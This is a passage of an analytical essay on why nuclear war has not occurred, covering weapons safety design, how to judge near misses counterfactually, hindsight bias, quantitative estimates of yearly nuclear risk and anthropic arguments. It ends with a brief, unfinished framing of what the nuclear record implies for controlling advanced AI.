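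Congress then asked the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes to review the whole stockpile. They found that only 52% of American weapons had the modern electrical safety system, introduced 13 years earlier, and only 25% had insensitive explosive. Their full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), praised the armed forces' care and professionalism but said that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade" had gone unattended. It attributed the delay largely to the priority given to military performance and new weapons.

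The end of the Cold War made the panel's recommendations easier to follow. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, reported in its paper *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved by 1995, largely because the government had retired the weapons in question. Specialists at a workshop in 2012 were not greatly concerned about the safety of American warheads. Accidents still happen, though. In 2008 a maintenance crew found signs of a fire that had burned unnoticed in a Wyoming missile silo five days earlier, although the warhead was undamaged.

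### How much of the record is due to design

The reason for the absence of a nuclear explosion changes over time.

| Period | Main protection of American weapons | Role of design |
|---|---|---|
| Until the late 1950s | Crews kept the core outside the bomb | Very large |
| Late 1950s to 1968 | Simple switches and one-point safety, with armed bombers constantly in the air for much of the time | Mixed |
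| 1968 to 1990 | No armed bombers on airborne alert; strong and weak links in some weapons from 1977 | Growing |
| Since 1990 | Modern safety systems in a much smaller stockpile | Large |

Luck probably mattered most in the years before 1968. One-point safety prevented nuclear explosions at Palomares and Thule. At Goldsboro, a safety switch prevented one, so the escape was not pure luck in Pelopidas's sense. But the switch was unreliable and had no backup, which makes the escape at least partly lucky in the everyday sense. Engineers developed the strong-link system after these accidents, partly in response to them, so it played no part in their outcomes.

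The most effective safety measure after 1968 may have been to stop flying armed bombers on alert. The House report notes that no American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since then. The United States ended the flights the day after the Thule crash, in a deliberate response to the accident. It had already cut them back after Palomares, but Stevens attributes that reduction mainly to their cost and to the growing number of missiles that could do the same job. Some of the improvement in safety was therefore a by-product of decisions officials made for other reasons.

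Other countries' safeguards are harder to judge. McNamara told a meeting in January 1963 that the Soviet Union was probably spending less than the United States on preventing accidental launches. Several Soviet submarines later sank with nuclear weapons aboard, including K-219 in October 1986, after an explosion in one of its missile tubes. None of these losses caused a nuclear explosion, but outsiders know too little about the warheads to say whether good design prevented one. They know similarly little about Pakistan's and North Korea's weapons today.

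## How to judge how close a near miss came to war

To say that an incident nearly caused a nuclear war is to make a counterfactual claim about what would have happened had some event gone differently. Nobody can rerun a crisis to test such a claim, although engineers can burn or crush a spare warhead part to learn what an accident would have done to it. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) list 60 incidents that may have threatened to become nuclear war, including the actual nuclear war of 1945. They do not say how close any of them came, because they consider that a matter of subtle historical interpretation on which experts disagree.

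The closeness of a near miss has to mean the probability of war, not the number of steps left before it. A captain whose submarine carries a nuclear torpedo could fire it by giving a few orders on any day of the voyage, but on nearly all those days the chance that he will is negligible.

### What makes a counterfactual credible

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for telling plausible what-ifs from implausible ones. The University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) discusses each of them. The table applies the six criteria to the claim that there would have been a nuclear war if Vasily Arkhipov had not been aboard the submarine B-59.

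| Criterion | What it asks for | Applied to B-59 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | An exact change and an exact result | Say who takes Arkhipov's place, and whether "war" means one torpedo or a full exchange |
| Logical consistency | Links that fit each other and the change | If discipline was too weak to restrain the captain, the crew's strict obedience cannot be one of the links |
| Minimal rewrite | As few altered facts as possible | Put Arkhipov on another submarine and leave the rest of the crisis alone |
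| Fit with theory | Links that agree with well-established generalisations | Use what is known about how exhausted, frightened crews behave |
| Fit with statistics | Links that agree with known frequencies | Ask how often officers under attack have used powerful weapons without orders |
| Projectability | Links that predict something testable elsewhere | Look at how other captains behaved under the same pursuit |

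The last row slightly lowers the estimated chance that a captain in this position would have fired. American ships also forced two other submarines with nuclear torpedoes to surface, and neither captain fired, but two cases cannot rule out a substantial risk.

The minimal-rewrite rule is especially useful for near misses. An event came close to war if one small change would have led to it, but not very close if war would have required a different president and a different Soviet plan.

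Even a small change to history can have large side effects. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, discusses the suggestion that Richard Nixon would have bombed the missile sites in Cuba if he had won the close 1960 election. This seems reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, but for the same reason he might have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Robert Kennedy's belief that several of his brother's advisers would probably have led the country into war as president has the same problem, unless we imagine them taking office only after the missiles had arrived.

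Later events may also undo the change. Lebow cites two historians who think that the Spanish Armada could have conquered England in 1588, but that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon because the next Spanish king was much less capable. Stanislav Petrov's false alarm may be similar. If he had told his superiors that the attack was real, Soviet radars would still have found nothing some 15 minutes later, and the Soviets might have recognized the alarm as false without him. But such a discovery would come too late if anyone had already launched a missile, because missiles can't be recalled.

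Long chains of events are unlikely even when every step is plausible. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and that his later music weakens romanticism, then nationalism, and so prevents the world wars. If a chain has five steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. The same arithmetic applies to a story that leads from a faulty chip to a nuclear war, but it gives the chance of only that one route. If ten independent routes to war each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 26%. A historian therefore has to say whether a claim concerns one particular route or any route.

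Lebow doubts that theory can help much to sort good counterfactuals from bad ones, because scholars of international relations have no generally accepted theories. Tetlock and Belkin worried that scholars in each school of thought could produce whatever counterfactuals suited them. Many arguments about near misses fit this description. For example, a follower of Waltz imagines a prudent general who stops the launch, while a follower of Perrow imagines a second fault that nobody foresaw.

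Documents have sometimes given better evidence of leaders' motives. After the Cuban crisis, many American officials believed that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had looked tougher in 1961. But Lebow reports evidence from the Gorbachev years suggesting that Khrushchev shipped the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop them.

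### How knowing the outcome distorts the estimate

Historians judge near misses knowing that no war followed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of its likelihood in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others read the same account with one of the outcomes presented as what had happened, though for most of these groups it was false.

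People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people judged an outcome more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

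The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. They had read that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, against 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. A historian who knows that October 1962 ended peacefully may likewise give too much weight to signs of caution. Trying to ignore the ending does not reliably prevent this. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

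Telling students that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, on average. If the same held for the missile crisis, a historian who would put the chance of war at one in three without knowing the ending would put it at one in five knowing that war was avoided. This is only an illustration, and the real shift might be smaller, because Fischhoff found a weaker effect for outcomes that already seemed likely.

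Attempts to repeat his work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, both added questions about depression and may be two reports of a single Brazilian study. The bias is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to correct a historical estimate by a fixed amount.

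Some revision of an estimate after the event is also justified. A judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two wars out of four, and then sees them win the fifth, should raise his estimate for the next such war. Similarly, each false alarm that ends harmlessly is a little evidence that false alarms usually end that way. Fischhoff admits that nobody can say how much revision is right for a single event. Nobody can disprove an estimate that the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, 7% or 98.6%, because the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100%.

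### How imagining other outcomes distorts it

Asking experts to consider more violent endings pushes estimates the other way. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when some peaceful ending to the Cuban crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. These are logically the same question, but the experts thought the outcome had been considerably more open when they considered the violent endings.

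Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), went further and had experts consider particular ways the crisis could have gone wrong, and the experts' estimates of the chance of war rose. Psychologists call this unpacking. Suppose an expert puts the chance of war at 20% and of peace at 80%. Asked separately about an air strike, an invasion, a clash at sea, a clash over Siberia and a Soviet move on Berlin, the same expert gives each a 7% chance of being the way war began. Those add up to 35%, which with the 80% for peace makes 115%, so at least one of the answers must be wrong.

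The higher figure is sometimes the right one. Kennedy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, so a list that included them would have corrected an omission. The sum shows only that the expert must reconsider something, and that a long list of dramatic possibilities can make war seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

Experts also differ in how open they are to such possibilities. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Someone who is sure that deterrence works already has an explanation for why there was no war in 1962, and so sees little need to consider whether a blocked ladder helped prevent one.

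Hindsight probably has more effect on an official history that begins with the peaceful result and works backwards, and unpacking on a book built around a series of narrow escapes. A careful judge can ask both of the experts' questions, compare the answers and make the probabilities add up to 100%. This exposes estimates that depend mainly on how the question was framed, though it will not produce the right number.

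### Three links from B-59 to nuclear war

Breaking an estimate into steps is one way to open it to criticism. For a nuclear war to begin with B-59, the crew would have had to fire the torpedo, the United States would have had to reply with a nuclear weapon, and the exchange would have had to grow into a full-scale war.

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks it would not be unreasonable to put the chance of the submarine firing at around 25% if the reports are correct, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon. Baum and colleagues note that in other accounts the submarine never came close to firing, so the low value in the table is 1%. For the other steps, the table uses the 10% to 50% range that Hellman used in 2008 for the chance that a first nuclear use in such a crisis would escalate to full-scale war.

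| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The crew fires the nuclear torpedo | 1% | 25% |
| The United States replies with a nuclear weapon | 10% | 50% |
| The exchange becomes a full-scale nuclear war | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 0.01% | 6.25% |

The estimated probability ranges from one in 10,000 to about one in 16, a 625-fold difference. Someone could use the same incident to argue that the risk from this submarine was close to that of Russian roulette or that it posed little danger to the world.

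Even this range depends on how the analyst divides the chain. Hellman treated everything between the first nuclear use and full-scale war as one step. Replacing the two steps with one of 10% to 50% gives a total of 0.1% to 12.5%. Using two steps instead cuts the low figure tenfold and halves the high one, without any new evidence. People tend to give each step a middling probability, so a chain with more steps usually produces a smaller estimate. This is the reverse of unpacking, where a longer list of possible disasters produces a larger estimate.

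Better records could narrow the first step, which contributes the most uncertainty. If historians agreed that the chance of firing was 5%, the total would still span a 25-fold range, from 0.05% to 1.25%. There are no records for the other two steps. Kennedy's restraint after the loss of the U-2 is some reason to expect he would have hesitated before responding, but a nuclear explosion among American warships would have been a far greater provocation.

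Hellman suggests using war games to estimate the likelihood of steps that have never happened. In 2018 General John Hyten, who then commanded American strategic forces, described a game that ended in global nuclear war. Such games may reveal routes to war that nobody had considered, but they are weaker evidence of how often leaders would take those routes, because players know that nobody will die.

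The basis for Hellman's 25% is also weak. He reasons in a similar way about Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, where a British general refused an American superior's order that he feared could lead to fighting with Russian troops. One of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman's rough first estimate is a 50% chance that another officer in the British general's place would have agreed. But a sample of two, with one on each side, is compatible with probabilities from about 1% to 99%. The sample is also biased, since the incident is famous because the British general refused.

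### Three checks on Petrov's alarm

Suppose the duty officer, the General Staff and the political leaders all had to believe Petrov's false alarm before anyone launched a missile. If each would believe one false alarm in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would believe one in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

That figure is far too low if all three levels depend on the same data. The General Staff might have little to go on except the duty officer's report, and the leaders little except the General Staff's. If the General Staff and the leaders each accept a false alarm nine times in ten once the level below has confirmed it, the chance that all three levels believe it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. That is 81 times the earlier figure and only slightly below the 10% chance that the duty officer believes it, so the second and third checks add little protection.

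Shared fear can have a similar effect even when people have separate sources. Suppose one false alarm in 20 comes in a very tense week, when each check misses 80% of them, and each check misses about 6% the rest of the time. Each check still misses one in ten on average. But all three checks now miss the same false alarm about 2.6% of the time, or one in 39, and nearly all of those failures happen in the tense weeks. Baum and colleagues describe an earlier model of the American warning system that, for the same reason, treats alarms in a crisis separately from alarms in calm periods.

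In September 1983, radar was the most independent check on the satellite alarm, but it took time. If Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation, or for explosions on their own soil, Petrov's alarm was very unlikely to cause a launch, whatever he reported. If they would have fired on satellite data alone, the 8% figure is a better estimate than one in 1,000. The estimate therefore depends more on Soviet launch policy, which is disputed, than on Petrov's character.

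### What an alarm caught in time is evidence of

Hellman compares each year of the nuclear age to a coin toss, and argues that a coin that teeters on its edge before landing gives more information than one that falls flat at once. His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. Its tyres had failed between 10 and 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. That month, a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Hellman thinks a proper study of the earlier failures might have led to Concorde being grounded in time.

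The Concorde example is also open to hindsight bias. Concordes had developed cracks in their wings, lost parts of their rudders in flight and had 55 engine problems that counted as significant risks, but none of these caused the crash. The tyres stand out now because we know how the crash happened. They did deserve attention beforehand, because their failure rate could be compared with the normal rate on other airliners. Historians cannot make a similar comparison for nuclear near misses, because there is no group of safer nuclear powers to provide a normal rate.

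Catching a false alarm can also be a sign of good safeguards, since that is their purpose. The two interpretations imply different patterns over many alarms. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 false alarms in a sturdy system, where each of three independent checks misses one in ten, and in a fragile one, where each misses half.

| Where the alarm stops | Sturdy system | Fragile system |
|---|---|---|
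| First check | 900 | 500 |
| Second check | 90 | 250 |
| Third check | 9 | 125 |
| Nowhere | 1 | 125 |

The most useful evidence is a count of all the alarms and how far each one went. A single alarm that stopped only at the third check would be strong evidence of a fragile system if it were picked at random, because a fragile system produces such cases about 14 times as often as a sturdy one. But historians work from archives and memoirs, which preserve the alarms caught late and mostly leave out those caught early. Even a sturdy system catches nine alarms in 1,000 that late, so one frightening story could come from either system.

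Hart and Goldwater's conference figures come closest to such a count. Over 18 months without a superpower crisis like that of 1962, there were 147 conferences about possible threats and only four at the next level, so the American system looks sturdy under those conditions. None of the four went any further, but four cases provide very little evidence about how likely that was. Even if each had carried a 50% chance of going further, there would have been about a 6% chance that none did.

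When there are no counts, the details of a single incident can help. It matters whether whatever stopped the alarm was meant to do so and would work again. In June 1980 officers compared the false numbers with data direct from the sensors, a check they could repeat every time. In Savitsky's case, a signalling officer was blocking the ladder, which no navy relies on as a safeguard. It also matters how many checks remained. A duty officer who dismisses an alarm has prevented less if there were several levels of command above him than if his report would have gone straight to a frightened president.

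The aftermath is also informative. A near miss has probably left the system safer if investigators find the cause and the fault does not recur. If they cannot reproduce the fault, as with the November 1979 alarm, the same weakness may still be there.

The hardest thing to establish is whether another officer would have done the same. Armed forces could partly test this by adapting Fischhoff's method. They could show serving officers the data from an old alarm without saying how it ended, and mix in data simulating real attacks so that "false alarm" was not always the right answer. Petrov's presence would look less important if nearly all the officers dismissed a warning of five missiles from Montana, and very lucky if half of them reported an attack.

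Officers in an exercise do not fear for their families, though, so they would probably do better than officers in a real alarm. The false alarm of November 1979 was closer to a realistic test, because the crews did not know the attack they were looking at was simulated. They recognized the alarm as false, but took about half the time a missile from a submarine near the coast might have needed to arrive.

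## What eighty years without nuclear war say about the yearly risk

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. That record is evidence about the danger even if historians never agree on how close any crisis came to nuclear war, and defenders of current policy often treat it as decisive. Hellman sums up their argument as "Nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, so let's not mess with success." How strong that argument is depends on how unlikely 81 years without nuclear use would be if the yearly risk were high.

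### What the record can rule out

If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, r, then the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − r)⁸¹. Bayes' rule uses this to update beliefs about r. For example, someone who thought in 1945 that yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 3% were equally likely would multiply the one-third probability of each by the chance of 81 years without nuclear war at that rate, then scale the results to add up to 100%.

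| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Belief in 1945 | Belief now (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 64% |
| 1% | 44% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 8% | 33% | 6% |

Her average estimate of the yearly risk falls from about 1.4% to 0.54%, mostly because eighty years without nuclear war make the 3% rate look unlikely. The record favours the 0.1% rate over the 1% rate by only about two to one. But over an 85-year lifetime, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to an 8% chance of nuclear war, and a yearly risk of 1% to a 57% chance. To favour the lower rate by ten to one, the record would have to last about 254 years in total, until roughly 2199.

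Eighty years without nuclear war are about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%, which is too little evidence to overturn a strong opinion. Someone who first thought 1% was ten times as likely as 0.1% should still think it nearly five times as likely. Dynomight's *Datasets that change the odds you exist* compares this to a friend who juggles chainsaws safely for a few months. Those months are some evidence that the hobby is safe, but they cannot outweigh the good reasons to think it dangerous.

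Laplace's rule is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It starts by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n years without a nuclear war, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which for 81 years is 1/83, or 1.2%. The starting assumption is odd, because it puts the expected yearly risk in 1945 at 50%. The result also depends on whether the count includes 1945, when the United States used nuclear weapons. Including that year raises the estimate to 2/84, or 2.4%.

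The record rules out a high constant yearly risk fairly well. If the risk had been above 3.6% every year, the chance of going 81 years without nuclear war would have been less than 5%.

But the risk has certainly not been constant. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. If war had a one-in-three chance in 1962 and a 0.2% chance in every other year, the chance of getting through all 81 years would have been about 57%, the same as with a constant yearly risk of 0.7%. Someone who knew only that there had been no war could not tell these two histories apart, yet the forecast for a calm year would be more than three times as high if the risk were constant.

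Hellman still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next great crisis will come. That is reasonable for estimating the average risk over many decades, but less so for estimating the risk next year. The early part of the record may also have little relevance today. Only one country had the bomb until 1949, so those years provide almost no evidence about the danger of war between two nuclear-armed countries.

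### Hellman's four steps

Near misses should add information that a count of years without nuclear war leaves out. In 2008 Hellman published what he believed was the first quantitative estimate of how often deterrence would fail. To keep the task manageable, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. His course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), explains the steps in plain language.

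He first counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6% a year, which he multiplied by a third to get 2%, because one of the three events led to a crisis. He then put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that that use would grow into full-scale war.

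0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

For comparison, Hellman puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at a modern nuclear power plant below 0.0001% a year. His estimated risk of nuclear war is therefore like the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 such plants.

The number of near misses cancels out of this calculation, because three events in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis in three events, is one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had found 30 possible triggers instead of three, he would have got the same 2%. He has since dropped the first step and estimates the frequency of crises directly.

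The rest of Hellman's estimate is judgement. For the chance that a crisis would turn nuclear, he drew on what Kennedy's circle remembered. Kennedy's odds and McNamara's fear that he might not live to see another Saturday suggested a high figure. Bundy's estimate was about 1%, and the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real fear of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because the advisers had not known about the torpedoes or had thought too little about battlefield weapons. That is a fair reason to raise Bundy's figure, but it does not show that the minimum should be 10%. With Bundy's 1% as the minimum, the low end of the range would be 0.002% a year.

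Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it excludes every war that starts elsewhere. It is a lower bound only if his figures for Cuba are not too high.

His later chapter puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, with a range of a third of a percent to 3%. He argues that 10% is too high because the world has survived for decades, and that 0.1% is too low because it would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before the danger became serious. With one Cuba-sized crisis every 66 years, that period would contain about 15, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That outcome is more likely than not only if each crisis carries at least a 4.5% chance of war. Many historians would accept a chance that high for the 1962 crisis, but Bundy would not have.

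### A model built on false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a narrower danger, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to show which combinations of failures lead to a disaster. In simplified form, the yearly rate for each kind of alarm is

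alarms per year × chance that the alarm reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

and the total is the sum over all kinds of alarm in both countries.

According to American records for 1977 to 1983, officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about possible threats. They also held six of the more serious threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years and none in the other four, for an average of 0.86 a year. If, as an illustration, 5% of these serious conferences had gone on to the president and he had launched in a third of those cases, the risk from American alarms alone would have been about 1.4% a year.

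The model treats crises separately. It assumes that one begins in about 2% of years, with a range from 0 to 6%, and lasts 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, a warning from only one kind of sensor can reach the leader if officers cannot explain it in time. Because most inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing values for those inputs from set ranges.

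| Assumption about calm periods | Average yearly risk | Median | Range covering 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader might launch on a false alarm | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| No leader would launch on a false alarm | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Comparing the rows shows, surprisingly, that about half the danger in the main version comes from calm periods, because calm days far outnumber crisis days. That half is real only if leaders would ever believe such an alarm in calm times, and Podvig's account of Soviet procedure suggests that Moscow would have waited.

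The weakest inputs are those for steps that have rarely or never happened. Barrett and colleagues know of only one case in which a false alarm led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Boris Yeltsin did not launch. For such steps they use the starting assumption behind Laplace's rule. With one case and no launch, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch, a figure that reflects the lack of evidence much more than how leaders behave.

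The same method also understates the reduction in risk from better sensors. With fewer past false alarms, the model has fewer examples of officers stopping them, so it gives each new alarm a higher chance of reaching the leader. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the total may still be too low because the model leaves out many ways the system could fail.

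### Why several estimates cluster near 1%

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war in their 2018 model. It has 14 connected scenarios, including deliberate first strikes, conventional wars that escalate, and terrorist explosions that a government mistakes for an enemy attack. Baum and one of his two co-authors, Barrett, had worked on the false-alarm model. This time the team gave no probability, because an estimate would have taken "considerable guesswork" and would probably have been quite mistaken. They also found remarkably few earlier attempts to model nuclear war or quantify its probability.

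Katzenstein cites an estimate from outside the field, by the statistician Nate Silver, that puts the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 0.35% a year. He in effect calls the figure "not unreasonable", though he doubts that such odds capture the danger. He takes it to mean that the world should expect at least one such war in the next 200 years, but at that rate the chance of at least one over that period would be only about even.

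| What the estimate covers | Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without it, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale war that begins with a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | 98% to 67% |
| American or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.02% to 7% | 98% to 0.3% |
| Major nuclear war from any cause | 0.33% to 3% | 76% to 8% |
| Large-scale nuclear war, Silver's figure | 0.35% | 75% |

Eighty years without nuclear war clearly conflict only with the highest false-alarm estimates. Even that conflict is weaker than it looks, because the false-alarm model describes warning systems that have existed only since about 1975.

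Barrett and colleagues check their model by comparing their median of 0.9% with Hellman's estimate of about 1%. The agreement is weak evidence for the model, because Hellman's figure covers all causes of war while theirs covers only one, and they took their estimate of how often crises occur from him. Laplace's rule also gives about 1% without using any data on near misses. So far, the models have helped more with understanding how a war might start than with estimating how likely one is.

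### Whether survivors can trust their own record

More fundamentally, the record may be misleading because people will always find that they have survived. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how large such a bias could be. In their example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 100 such worlds, 50 would have no eruption, and people would survive in five of the other 50. Five of the 55 worlds that still have people, or about 9%, would therefore have an eruption in their past. Estimating the risk from those worlds' histories would give 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

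In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving worlds with a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As Q approaches zero, this share does too, however dangerous the worlds are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly have wiped out humanity. They were thinking mainly of natural hazards such as asteroids and eruptions.

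*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, replies that survival is evidence of a low risk, and that this cancels the bias. In the volcano example, suppose people do not know whether their world is dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption, or safe, with a 1% chance. A history with no eruption is about twice as likely in a safe world (99% against 50%). Someone worried about the bias would compare only worlds that still have people. Among those, 99.9% of the safe worlds and 91% of the dangerous ones have no eruption in their past, a ratio of only 1.1 to one. But a safe world is also 1.8 times as likely to still have people, and multiplying 1.1 by 1.8 brings the ratio back to about two to one.

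The essay also describes a game of Russian roulette with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and the player picks one without knowing which is which. If he survives the first pull and has to play again, he should keep the same gun. Players who plan to keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who plan to swap have about a one in 1,000 chance. Someone who thinks that surviving the first pull is no evidence about which gun he holds would have no reason to prefer keeping it.

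The essay argues that the bias still holds despite this reply only if there are a great many inhabited planets and people reason as if they were picked at random from only those observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. The second condition seems arbitrary, since it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean on another planet. The reply looks right for anyone who wants a probability to act on, as the example of the two guns shows, although philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

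Much of this dispute may not matter for nuclear war, because even a large one would probably leave many people alive, and they would know it had happened. One contributor to *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, points out that if near misses had often ended in war, there should be many possible histories with survivors living in a ruined world. People today could have been among those survivors but are not, so the absence of nuclear war is evidence about the risk. In the formula, with P still at 50%, raising Q from 10% to 90% reduces the error from a factor of 5.5 to less than 1.06.

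*Nuclear Fine Tuning*, another online essay, argues that the effect remains if a war would greatly reduce the population, because most people would then live in histories without one. This follows only if we reason as though each of us were picked at random from all the people in all possible histories. On that assumption, if a war would kill half of humanity, the record favors a 0.1% yearly risk over a 1% risk by 1.6 to one instead of about two to one. If it would kill nine people in ten, the ratio falls to 1.1 to one, and the record is almost no evidence about which of the two rates is right. Ordinary updating is therefore enough unless a war would kill most of humanity and this way of counting people is correct.

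Pelopidas's warning about survivors therefore does not make 81 years of peace worthless as evidence.

### Whether the numbers disguise ignorance

Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland object to estimating nuclear risk at all. OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* summarises their case, which they aim mainly at diplomats who want to build arms control around "risk reduction". They argue that meaningful estimates need knowledge that nobody can get in a secretive world where a single unforeseen error could be disastrous. They think risk analysis encourages officials to believe they can manage the danger, and that its main advocates have put too much faith in leaders' control. They also point out that people have used the language of risk to argue both for deep cuts in arsenals and for new weapons and a return to nuclear testing. If nobody can measure the risk, nobody can use risk analysis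 to choose between these policies.

They do not oppose hotlines or locks on warheads, but they would rather advocates argue for such measures directly, on moral grounds or from a general principle of restraint.

Hellman replies, in effect, that a rough estimate is better than an unstated guess. The world could live indefinitely with deterrence that failed once in 100 million years, as rarely as an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits the Earth, but not with a 1% risk of failure each year. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is enough to distinguish these cases. He adds that looking for chains of failure can reveal overlooked dangers, even if nobody calculates the total risk.

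More modestly, Barrett and colleagues ask readers to pay less attention to any single figure than to ranges and trends, and they use their model to compare remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both secretly took their missiles off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. Keeping submarines away also does better if no leader would launch in calm periods. That ranking could be right even if every figure is ten times too high, but it depends on the model's structure being right. For example, the model does not account for the possibility that a country might exploit a promise to keep submarines away by moving its own back for a surprise attack.

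The objection is strongest against exact figures such as "2% a year", which can look like measurements but rest on one crisis and one Norwegian rocket launch. It is weaker against rough comparisons, which the critics also make when they say that experts have systematically underestimated the chance of disaster. A government that keeps missiles ready to launch has likewise judged the danger small enough to accept, whether or not it has written down a number.

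Some of the uncertainty about the yearly risk comes from withheld data. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm counts in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to use counts that were about thirty years old. Newer counts would show how often false alarms come close to requiring a president's decision, but not how a president would react to a convincing alarm.

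## What each explanation implies for plans to end the danger from AI

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for regulating artificial intelligence when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Many people who worry about advanced AI reason from the nuclear record in this way. Some fear that systems more capable than people could escape human control, and others that governments or terrorists could use them to kill on a huge scale. They want a designed exit, a deliberate plan that ends an acute technological danger or makes it lastingly small. Whether the nuclear age gives any reason to trust such a plan depends partly on why there has been no nuclear war.

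### Two arguments from one history

Optimists argue from control:

1. Nuclear weapons could have destroyed civilisation and have not.
2. People prevented it, through deterrence, a norm against use, agreements and safeguards.
3. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that allowed those methods to work.
4. People can therefore control AI.

Pessimists argue from luck:

1. Nuclear weapons could have destroyed civilisation and have not.
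2. Good fortune explains this, because control failed at some of the most dangerous moments.
3. AI will be at least as hard to control.
4. No plan for AI therefore deserves trust.

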